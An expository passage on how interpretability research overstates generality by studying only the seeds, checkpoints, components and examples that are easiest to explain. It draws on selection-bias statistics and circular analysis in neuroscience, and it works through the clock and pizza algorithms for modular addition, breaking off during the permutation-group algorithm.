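# Selection bias from studying only the interpretable subset of trained models

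## What interpretability studies claim, and where cases get filtered out

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Suppose a team trains ten networks on the same task, works out how the one that is easiest to interpret reaches its answers, and publishes the explanation. Many readers will assume the explanation applies to all ten, and to any other network trained the same way.

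The explanation may be entirely correct for the network the team studied, but the other nine may work differently, or in ways nobody has managed to explain. In that case, the published result suggests more understanding than the field has. The studied cases differ from the rest because researchers chose them partly for being easier to explain, which is a form of selection bias. The same bias can affect the choice of networks, moments in training, parts of a network, tasks, or example inputs shown in a figure.

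### Networks, their parts, and how researchers test an explanation

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, whose results depend on numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs are mostly right. The *training seed* is the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so changing only the seed produces a different network. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a network saved at one point in its training.

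The smallest unit inside a model is the *neuron*, which combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a single number, its activation. Language models predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Most also contain *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many interpretability studies examine, has 144 attention heads. Neurons and attention heads are both *components*, parts that researchers can study individually.

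A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle. In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the circuits approach, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treated features as directions in the space of a layer's activations, because a single neuron often mixes several features. Such neurons are called polysemantic; one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A common remedy is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. An extra "error node" can hold whatever the features miss, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard this partial fix as inadequate because everything unexplained ends up there.

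Researchers call a small set of connected components a *circuit* when they claim it carries out a particular behaviour. They test the claim by changing the components' activations. Ablation removes a component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with the same component's activation on a different input. For example, if patching activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the patched components carry information about the country.

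Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used both deletion and replacement on a small network that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. The network's loss, a measure of its error, was about 0.000002. Deleting the main quantity that, by their explanation, the network computes raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the relevant neurons with the exact values that the explanation predicts lowered the loss by 70%. The replacement test measures *faithfulness*, the general term for how closely an explanation, run in place of the network, reproduces what the network does.

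Many interpretability methods involve random choices, such as which prompts to sample or how to initialize a sparse autoencoder. The *analysis seed* fixes these choices and does not affect the network under study. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran one circuit-finding procedure with 40 analysis seeds on each of 100 image classes. Pairs of circuits for the same class had an average overlap of 0.973, measured as the fraction of all components in either circuit that appear in both. This high agreement is evidence that the procedure is stable, but it does not show whether a network from a new training seed would contain the same circuit. Papers that report results "across seeds" do not always make clear which seed they varied.

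### Strong and weak universality

A result about one network is much more useful if other networks work the same way. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) examined whether they do in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts, and all four reached nearly equal accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For every neuron in one network, they then searched the same layer of another for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. They concluded that some features appear reliably across networks, while others appear in one network and have no single-neuron counterpart in another. Their figure shows the eight best and eight worst matches side by side. Showing only the best matches would have made the paper look like strong evidence for convergence.

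Olah and colleagues made universality, the idea that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, one of their three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. They had seen curve detectors in four families of image classifier, but called their evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether most features recur this way or only a few low-level visual ones. They compared features they already understood in InceptionV1, so the comparison could not show how often a randomly chosen neuron has a counterpart in other models. In their view, if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one at a time.

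Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. *Strong universality* is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways, and *weak universality* is the claim that networks share common principles but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their results from networks trained on a family of algebra problems supported the weak form and counted against the strong one. They concluded that reverse-engineering a single network is not enough to understand how networks behave in general.

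The weak form is harder to refute, and its content depends on how broadly the principle is worded. The unit of comparison also matters, because the same data can show networks agreeing at the level of groups but differing at the level of single features. Li and colleagues found that groups of neurons in different networks often span the same low-dimensional subspace, even where the individual neurons divide it up differently. Similarly, according to the summary of recent work in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds share some of their features one to one, and the features that rarely have a match are concentrated in smaller subspaces that do recur.

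### From training run to published explanation

Researchers make a series of choices before publishing a study, and each choice can exclude cases. The *selection rule* is the test, stated or unstated, that decides which cases stay. Its effect is easiest to see from the *explained share*, the number of cases that an explanation fits divided by the number of all cases that the team trained or examined. The *unexplained remainder* is the cases that the explanation does not fit, or the part of a network's behaviour that it leaves out.

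Researchers sometimes discard a network before trying to interpret it because it failed to learn its task. This is often reasonable, since a network that cannot do a task has no working mechanism for it, but readers can judge the exclusion only if the paper mentions it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models that researchers deliberately train to have odd habits, as test cases for interpretability methods. It reports excluding one of 96 models trained to imitate others because that model was incoherent.

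Cases can also be filtered out when researchers choose which training run to study. For large models they often have no choice because, as Trott (2025) acknowledges in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, developers of most models release neither alternative seeds nor intermediate checkpoints. Labour is another limit, since finding a circuit still took a lot of manual work when *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) appeared. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint. Researchers who study the only available run haven't picked it from several, but they still have a sample of one. With small networks, a team can train dozens and pick among them, and readers can't detect this selection unless the paper gives both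 the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them.

The choice of which run to study can matter even when all runs are equally accurate. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether a binary string contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then looked for the smallest set of units in each network that carries the running answer, meaning that patching those units changes the output as expected more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. A team that looked for the neatest circuit would publish a two-unit explanation, even though two thirds of the runs have no circuit that small.

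Results can also change between checkpoints of a single run. In one language model that He and colleagues followed, the smallest sufficient set of attention heads, under a stricter threshold of 95%, went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy did not change. Always using the final checkpoint avoids selecting for clean results, unlike searching the checkpoints for a clean one. If a paper names only one checkpoint, readers can't tell which approach it used.

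Researchers filter cases more openly when they choose a behaviour to study. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the workflow of earlier circuit studies in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers pick a behaviour, build a set of prompts that brings it out and choose a score for it. They decide how finely to divide the network, then patch components one by one to remove those the behaviour does not need. For example, GPT-2 small completes the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Researchers usually prefer such clearly defined behaviours because, according to Conmy and colleagues, their circuits are easier to interpret than those behind vague behaviours. They add that researchers repeat the steps with slightly different prompts or divisions "until they are satisfied with the explanation". Published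 studies usually leave out the prompts that gave unclear results and the behaviours that a team tried and dropped.

Selecting components is part of the method itself. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, ACDC, works backwards from the output and tries to cut each connection in turn. With G for the full network, H for the circuit so far and H′ for the circuit without the connection under test, the algorithm makes the cut permanent if

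D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where D measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities lie from the network's, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. For the year-completion task this left 68 of about 32,000 connections. A reader can see the threshold and the count, so the filter is in plain view, although many individually small effects may add up to something that matters. Choosing neurons by hand is less transparent. When a paper presents five neurons that respond to recognisable things, it makes a great difference whether the team looked at five or at five thousand.

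A single neuron can look easier to interpret than it is. Researchers usually guess what a neuron does by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that this produces illusions, because it doesn't check whether other inputs with the same feature also activate the neuron. For example, the top twenty inputs may all contain a date even though the neuron doesn't activate on most dates. Sharkey and colleagues also report that strongly activating examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space.

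Publication is the last filter, and the finished paper may give few clues to the earlier ones. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list "cherry-picking" among the field's pitfalls, meaning results shown only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines whether outsiders could detect it in a neighbouring field, which explains automated decisions by describing how an input would have had to differ to change the outcome. It concludes that, even under strong assumptions about transparency, selective reporting can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation. A successful rerun of the stated procedure also doesn't show whether the team considered alternatives and left them out. These results don't automatically apply to circuits, because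 outsiders can often obtain the same network and examine other components, but they apply better to discarded training runs, which only the original team has.

### One network, a population of networks, or a method

How much harm the filtering does depends on the claim. Trott borrows a distinction from psychology between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which generalises over a population. "This network does X" is an idiographic claim. Leaving out other training runs doesn't weaken it, and someone who needs to know how one deployed model works may have no interest in the others. But the claim does suffer if prompts, components or counterexamples are dropped, because they are part of the case it describes. An idiographic claim can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to selection. Lan and colleagues recount that a second team's explanation of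 a mechanism conflicted with the one Chughtai and colleagues had given, and that a third paper found both partly correct and traced the conflict to differences in method.

"Networks like this do X" is a nomothetic claim, meaning it generalizes across a class of networks, so the choice of run and checkpoint is central. How much a filtered sample inflates such a claim depends on how many cases dropped out and how they differ from those that stayed. To work that out, researchers must first define the population the claim covers. Trott identifies a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, so "like this" might mean new seeds, other sizes or different text. Public models are not a random sample of any of these populations, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. Biderman and colleagues point out that a researcher who averages over seeds has implicitly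 decided that the differences between them are noise.

The claim also needs a standard for calling two circuits the same. Trott proposes five: they may perform the same function, form at the same point in training, sit in the same position, relate to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Circuits can meet one standard but not another. For example, attention heads that look back one token form at similar times across training seeds but in different positions. A team that chooses its standard after seeing the results could therefore pick one that the results satisfy, which would add another source of selection bias. Trott considers sharing a function the minimum, and the other four additional evidence.

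For the claim "this method explains networks", the population is the networks and tasks on which someone might use the method. The claim can hold even where strong universality fails. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) applied one recipe for finding attention heads to six small language models that differed only in training seed, and found a different small set of heads in each. Removing the chosen heads nearly destroyed the tested ability, while removing the same number of random heads did almost nothing. This is good evidence for the method on that architecture and task, and evidence against a single circuit common to all six models.

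The test cases for interpretability methods are also filtered. Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC largely against circuits already found by hand, because a test needs a known answer, which limits it to behaviours that people have already managed to analyse. They did report settings in which the algorithm failed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that work on toy models and small fragments of larger ones may produce "cherry-picked" achievements, and Sharkey and colleagues called evaluations on tasks that nobody had cherry-picked "relatively uncommon".

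A count of successes also needs a baseline, because a method can appear to succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of standard methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal tests, giving plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. Some models are also harder to interpret than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the difficulty depended strongly on how a model had been trained to show an unusual behavior, and a more realistic way of building such models often made them harder to interpret than the common shortcuts did. A method that always succeeds on the easier models may therefore do much worse on the harder ones.

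## When leaving out the hard cases distorts a conclusion, and by how much

Leaving out cases does not always bias a result. If a disk failure destroys three of twenty trained networks, the other seventeen are probably representative of all twenty, because disk failures have nothing to do with how a network computes its answers. When the missing cases differ from the rest, a simple formula gives the size of the error.

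### The inflation formula

Suppose a team keeps a share p of its cases, with an average score of m₁, and drops the rest, which average m₀. The average over all cases is

true average = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, start from the same equation to analyse surveys that some people do not answer. If the team reports only m₁, subtracting the true average gives the amount by which the report is too high:

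inflation = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

In an invented example, a team trains 20 networks and scores how faithfully its explanation reproduces each one. It keeps 12 networks that average 90% and drops 8 that average 10%. The average across all 20 is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58%, but the team reports 90%. The inflation is 32 points, which is the dropped share (0.4) times the gap between the groups (80 points). With the same gap, dropping only one network would inflate the average by 4 points. Dropping 8 networks that averaged 85% would inflate it by 2.

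Economists face this problem when they study wages, which they can observe only for people who work. In *Sample Bias As A Specification Error*, a 1977 working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1979, Heckman treated selection as a fault in the statistical model and proposed simple estimators to correct it, using women's labour supply as the example. These corrections need some information about the excluded cases and an assumption about how they were excluded. An interpretability team has the information because it trained the networks it dropped, but its readers usually see only m₁.

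Even the correct average, 58%, can mislead, because no network in the example scores near it. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* recommends that psychologists and neuroscientists estimate how many individuals show an effect, as well as its average size. In one of the paper's simulations, the average effect across the population was zero, yet 32 of 50 participants showed a clear effect when tested individually, some in one direction and some in the other. The paper estimated from those tests that 62% of the population would show the effect, with a 96% interval from 47% to 76%. For the 20 networks, reporting that the explanation fits 12 and fails on 8 is more informative than reporting an average of 58%. The inflation formula also works for these counts if each network is scored as 100% when the explanation fits and 0% when it doesn't.

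### Networks that failed the task and networks that resisted explanation

Suppose that 4 of 20 networks never learn their task, and that the explanation fits 10 of the 16 that do. If the team drops the four failures, the explained share is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, which is correct for networks that learned the task but not for all training runs. If the team also drops the six successful networks that the explanation doesn't fit, the share becomes 10 out of 10. A paper that reported this as the share for "networks that learned the task" would overstate it by 37.5 percentage points.

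Survey researchers narrow their populations in much the same way. Horowitz and Manski examined an American survey that tried to interview a random sample of 6,812 young people in 1979 and asked about their employment in 1991. Of these, 701 never gave an interview, and another 555 were interviewed at the start but did not answer the employment question in 1991. Researchers often leave out the first group, which lowers the share of missing answers from 18.4% to 9.1%. Their results then describe only the kind of person who agreed to the first interview.

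An accuracy cutoff meant to exclude failed networks can also exclude unexplained ones. Networks that reach 99% accuracy but not 99.9% may have messier mechanisms, and a strict cutoff would count them as failures. Setting the cutoff before looking inside any network prevents the team from adjusting it to get a cleaner result, but it doesn't remove any correlation between accuracy and tidiness. The conclusion still applies only to networks above the cutoff.

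### When the selection rule is the explanation

Suppose a team tests the claim that every network that learns a task uses a certain mechanism, M, but keeps only the networks in which it finds M. M will then explain 100% of the kept networks, whether it occurs in 95% of all successful networks or in 5%. In the formula, m₁ is 100% and m₀ is 0%, so the inflation equals the entire dropped share. Any set of networks would have produced the same result, so it is no evidence that M is universal. A team can make this mistake through wording alone, for instance by saying that networks without M have not "properly" learned the task, although they answer just as accurately.

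A selection rule that is only correlated with the explanation produces a weaker version of the same error. Suppose M occurs in half of all networks, and a team keeps only the networks whose internal activity looks tidy. If 90% of the networks with M look tidy and 20% of the others do, then out of every 100 networks, the team keeps 45 with M and 10 without it. The team finds M in 82% of the networks it kept, compared with 50% of all networks.

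Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) defines an analysis as circular if its data were selected for showing the effect of interest or a related one. The problem became prominent in brain imaging because a scanner measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers must choose which to study closely.

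*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows how large the effect can be. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions, then trained a simple classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. From brain activity, the classifier identified the type of object and the type of judgement each with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

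They then repeated the analysis without letting the test data influence the choice of voxels. Accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the type of judgement. For the type of object it fell to about 75%, still well above chance. The circular analysis had therefore made the two original findings look equally strong, when one was real but exaggerated and the other had no support.

Circular selection can also distort results about a real effect. In a simulation by the same team, a brain region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. The team located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. In 20 of 100 simulations, the difference between A and B was significant, where a sound test would give about 5. This happened because voxels whose activity in condition A was high by chance were more likely to be included in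 the region. The team noted that circularity makes findings more attractive to authors, reviewers and editors.

The same error was behind many surprisingly strong links between brain activity and personality. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had used the same data both to select voxels that correlated with the personality measure and to calculate the correlation they reported for those voxels. To show how little such a figure means, Vul and colleagues compared ten days of temperature readings from an Alaskan island with 3,315 financial instruments traded in New York. They kept only the strongest matches, which had an average correlation of −0.87.

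Other statisticians and neuroscientists argued more about the cause of the inflation than about the inflation itself. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that many of the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, pointed out that the problem was a type of selection bias, neither new nor unique to brain imaging. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and three other participants in the debate compared their views and agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less common.

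The usual remedy is to select cases with one set of data and test them with another, but the second set has to match the claim. The five researchers agreed that a conclusion about the people already studied needs only new data from those people, while a conclusion about the population needs new people. In interpretability, a team can use new prompts to confirm that a circuit explains the network where they found it. To test whether other networks contain the circuit, the team needs networks trained from new seeds, and has to count all of them.

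### Showing the best run

Describing only the best of several trained networks is the strictest form of selection. If scores are roughly normally distributed across runs, the best of 5 runs averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 averages 1.54 above it. Suppose explanations of networks from one recipe have a mean faithfulness of 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A team would then report about 82% on average if it showed the best of 5, and about 85% if it showed the best of 10. For the best of 5, the inflation formula also gives an overstatement of about 12 points, which is four fifths of the gap between 82% and the other four runs' average of about 67%.

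Whether the 82% is accurate for the chosen network depends on why the scores vary. If the networks really differ, the best one will score about 82% again on new prompts, although that figure doesn't represent the recipe. If the scores differ only because of which prompts the team happened to sample, the same network should score about 70% on a second test. If each source contributes half of the variance, the expected score is about 76%. Retesting the chosen network on new prompts therefore removes the part of the gain due to luck, but the network is still an unusually good example.

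Vul and colleagues found a close parallel in brain imaging, where 38% of their survey respondents had reported the correlation at the single voxel where it was highest. This exaggerates the result more than averaging over all the voxels that pass a threshold. Grouping cases after seeing their scores can also make chance variation look like a pattern. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes researchers who find no overall change in neurons' firing rates after an intervention, then divide the neurons by their starting activity. The less active neurons seem to speed up, partly because some of them had low activity at the first measurement only by chance.

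The same selection can happen when researchers choose an example for a figure, where there may be no score to correct. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that inspecting visualizations by eye can lead to cherry-picking, intentional or not. They argue that interpretability researchers too often assume, without checking, that individual examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. A vivid picture can make readers feel strongly that they understand the phenomenon, even when the example is unusual.

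### What a few seeds can establish

Small samples leave a lot of room for exceptions, even when a team reports every run. If the explanation fits a share q of all networks from a recipe, the chance that it fits n randomly chosen ones is qⁿ. The lowest share compatible with n successes out of n, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the value of q for which that chance is 5%:

lowest compatible share = 0.05^(1/n).

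For five successes in five seeds, this comes to 55%. The explanation could fail on nearly half of all networks trained with this recipe and still fit all five that the team trained.

| Networks tested, all explained | Lowest compatible share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |

The first seed often shouldn't count as a test, because the team developed its explanation by studying that network, so the explanation was bound to fit it. Counting only the other four successes lowers the smallest compatible share from 55% to 47%, and the team can no longer conclude that the explanation fits a majority of networks. Omitting a failure also inflates this figure. Four successes in five fresh seeds are compatible with a true share as low as 34%, but if the team drops the failure and reports four out of four, readers will calculate 47%.

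Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, made this calculation for studies of monkeys and other animals, which often report an effect in one animal and replicate it in a second. They allowed for a 5% chance of a false positive in each animal's test, which lowers the figures slightly. An effect in two animals implies only that at least 18% of the population has it, and an effect in three raises this to 34%. Researchers need five successes out of five to conclude that at least 50% of the population has the effect, nine out of nine for 70%, and thirty out of thirty for 90%. Fries and Maris consider 50% the lowest useful value, and conclude that a second or third animal adds too little to interest the scientific community.

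Collecting more data from the same animal doesn't help researchers generalize to other animals. Fries and Maris explain that if researchers record 60 neurons in one monkey and 40 in another and analyse them together, their conclusion concerns the neurons of those two monkeys, because the sample still contains only two monkeys. Likewise, a team that tests a circuit on 10,000 prompts can learn very precisely how one network behaves on such prompts, but it has still examined only one network.

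All of these figures assume that the tested networks are a random sample from the population the claim covers. Networks trained from new seeds with a fixed recipe nearly meet this condition, but publicly available models don't. Five successes on five well-known language models are therefore weaker evidence about language models in general than the table suggests.

### Runs that nobody reported

When a paper gives the total number of runs but omits some results, readers can still calculate limits on the share of runs its explanation fits. The lower limit counts every missing run as a failure, and the upper limit counts every one as a success. If a team trained ten networks but reported only six, and the explanation fits all six, then it fits between 60% and 100% of the ten. The width of that range equals the share of missing runs.

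Horowitz and Manski apply the same bounds to the employment survey. Of the people who answered in 1991, 78.0% had a job. Because 18.4% of the original sample gave no answer, the true rate could be anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%. Sampling error shifts each end of that range by only about 1.3 points, so a much larger survey with the same response rate would have been hardly more informative. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had already used these bounds in 1954 to judge how far refusals could have affected the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour.

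With only ten networks, sampling error also matters. Six successes out of six, taken at face value, are compatible with a success rate as low as 61% for the recipe as a whole. If the four missing networks were failures, the correct count is six out of ten, which is compatible with a rate as low as 30%.

To narrow the range, readers have to assume something about the missing cases, and the assumption can be hard to notice. With the employment survey's standard weights, which are meant to correct for missing people, the employment rate is 79.6%. That figure is possible only if 86.7% of the people who didn't answer had jobs, a higher rate than among those who answered. Horowitz and Manski contrast this with research that found lower employment among people who left the survey. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) calls the general trade-off the "Law of Decreasing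 Credibility", meaning that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Treating the six reported networks as typical of all ten assumes that the missing four would look the same. This is plausible if the team ran out of time, but doubtful if it analysed all ten and then chose which six to report.

If a paper doesn't say how many networks the team trained, readers can't calculate even the worst-case effect of leaving out the failures, because six successes could come from six runs or from sixty.

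### What one clear case can prove

Researchers can justify studying only a clean case if they claim only that such a case exists. Fries and Maris ask how many talking dogs an editor should require before publishing a report of one. One is enough to show that a dog can talk, and nobody would conclude from it that most dogs do. They recommend that journals accept studies of a single animal, since studies of two support few conclusions beyond the sample. Similarly, one well-tested network can prove that training sometimes produces a particular mechanism, which may be surprising and important in itself.

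Sciences tend to start with easy cases, where researchers can develop methods and form ideas to test elsewhere. All five participants in the circular-analysis debate rejected the idea that neuroscientists should do less exploratory work. One of them, Russell Poldrack, wrote that restricting the field to its existing models and methods would virtually guarantee failure. They also wanted researchers to label exploratory results as such, and several said that a finding needs confirmation on new data before others treat it as established. Trott similarly thinks that no single interpretability study has to test every way in which circuits might correspond across models, but that generality is still an important question even though it is difficult to test.

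The defence fully protects only the first of the three kinds of claim, "this network does X". It does not protect "networks like this do X", because that depends on how many other networks do the same. For "this method explains networks", one success shows that the method can work, but not how often. A team can move from the first kind of claim to the second without noticing, for example by writing "transformers" when it studied one transformer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between what researchers measure and what they make claims about as one of four basic ways interpretability studies go wrong.

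Even a claim about one network needs to be tested on inputs that played no part in the search for the pattern. A team that searches thousands of components for a striking pattern will probably find one by chance, just as Vul and colleagues found stocks that followed the weather in Alaska. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the explanation is the only one. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, large networks often contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well. For this reason, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) advises authors to check whether they have written "the" circuit without testing alternatives, and whether they have claimed generality from a single set of inputs.

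No number of clean examples can prove that all networks trained on a task use the same mechanism, but a single network shown to use a different one is enough to refute the claim. A team that sets aside its hardest network may therefore be discarding its most informative result.

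## Seeds in small arithmetic networks: how many fit the published explanation

Small arithmetic networks make it practical to measure how often an explanation fits. Researchers can train a hundred of them from different seeds and check each one on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model. Researchers have also made some of their strongest claims of full understanding about these networks. Most of the work concerns two tasks, modular addition (where numbers wrap around as on a clock) and combining permutations.

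### The clock explanation of modular addition

In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus, as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller model of the same kind as today's language models, to do this addition. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

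The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, so it had memorized answers without learning to add. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Inside the network, the change was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues found that it memorized the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it developed a general method, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. It then lost the memorized answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped. The training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the general method because memorizing needs larger weights. A network saved before the final stage contains both mechanisms, so researchers who wait until the end have a simpler network to explain.

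The general method treats numbers as angles. For a chosen whole number k, the frequency, the network represents a by the position on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does the same for b. It then combines the two positions with trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

which give the position of the sum. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

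cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 with k = 35, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely added the scores from five frequencies. Later researchers named this method the clock algorithm.

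The formula reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%. The fit was less complete for individual neurons, since a simple one-frequency formula explained more than 85% of the variation in only 433 of the 512. When the team replaced those 433 with their formulas and left the other 79 unchanged, the loss rose by only 3%. When it instead reduced the output of all 512 neurons to the ten directions that the explanation uses, the loss halved. The network's performance therefore doesn't seem to depend on whatever else the 79 neurons compute, which the explanation doesn't describe.

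The team then checked four more networks that differed only in their training seed. The trigonometric formulas explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variation along the directions the networks used to read off their answers. Removing the important frequencies made each network worse than guessing. But these networks used three or four frequencies instead of five, and no two of the five networks shared more than one frequency. Weak universality predicts this variation, which counts against the strong form.

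The explanation therefore fitted all five networks. The team had developed it on the first, and success in the other four is compatible with the explanation fitting as few as 47% of such networks. Nanda and colleagues also reported broadly consistent results with other moduli, numbers of layers and amounts of training data, which is evidence that the method isn't specific to one setup.

### Clocks, pizzas and one common family

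Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks solve modular addition differently. Small changes to the design settings or starting weights could lead a network to learn a different algorithm from the same training data. Some of their networks used the clock algorithm, some used one they called the pizza algorithm, and others ran several algorithms in parallel or followed more complicated procedures.

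A pizza network in effect averages the two positions on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The direction of the midpoint still gives the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, discuss a method of this kind, in which each answer's score is proportional to

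|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock score. The first factor shrinks towards zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, and that frequency then gives almost no information about the answer. The network therefore has to use several frequencies, so that another one can supply the answer for those pairs.

The usual measure of fit can hide this difference. If a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain about 81% of the variation in its scores (the exact limit is 8/π²), because the extra factor changes the size of a score but not its sign. A team that accepted 80% as a good fit would count a pure pizza network as a clock. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues examined all did better than that on a closely related measure, so they look more like clocks. But a high percentage supports an explanation only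 if the known alternatives would score lower.

More recently, researchers have argued that the variety is superficial. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) propose that networks of several designs all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a roughly evenly spaced set of numbers, and together the groups leave only one candidate. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues treated all the neurons that share a frequency as one object and compared its shape across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that the designs associated with clocks and pizzas learn equivalent shapes and use the same algorithm.

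The networks count as using one algorithm partly because the algorithm is defined more broadly. The clock and pizza scores share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), but the pizza score is also multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Researchers who agree on every measurement can therefore count either one algorithm or two, depending on whether they include the second factor. The distinction still matters for identifying the sums on which a network is least confident, because a pizza network gets a weaker signal from a frequency when the two numbers are far apart on that frequency's circle.

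Showing that networks meet a broader definition can still be a discovery if they could have failed to meet it. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experimental results matched the prediction. The definition alone could not guarantee this result. It supports weak universality for modular addition, but it doesn't show that an explanation of one network's individual neurons will fit another network.

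### Permutations as matrices

The second task is to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects, by doing one after another. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called S₅. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine to make another in the set and each one can be undone. The numbers on a 113-hour clock also form a group, called C₁₁₃, so modular addition is a special case of combining members of a group.

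Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all groups. It relies on the fact that a group's members can stand for matrices, which are square grids of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. Their algorithm has three steps. The network first turns the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). It then multiplies them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the correct answer. For every candidate answer c, it finally computes

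tr(ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹)),

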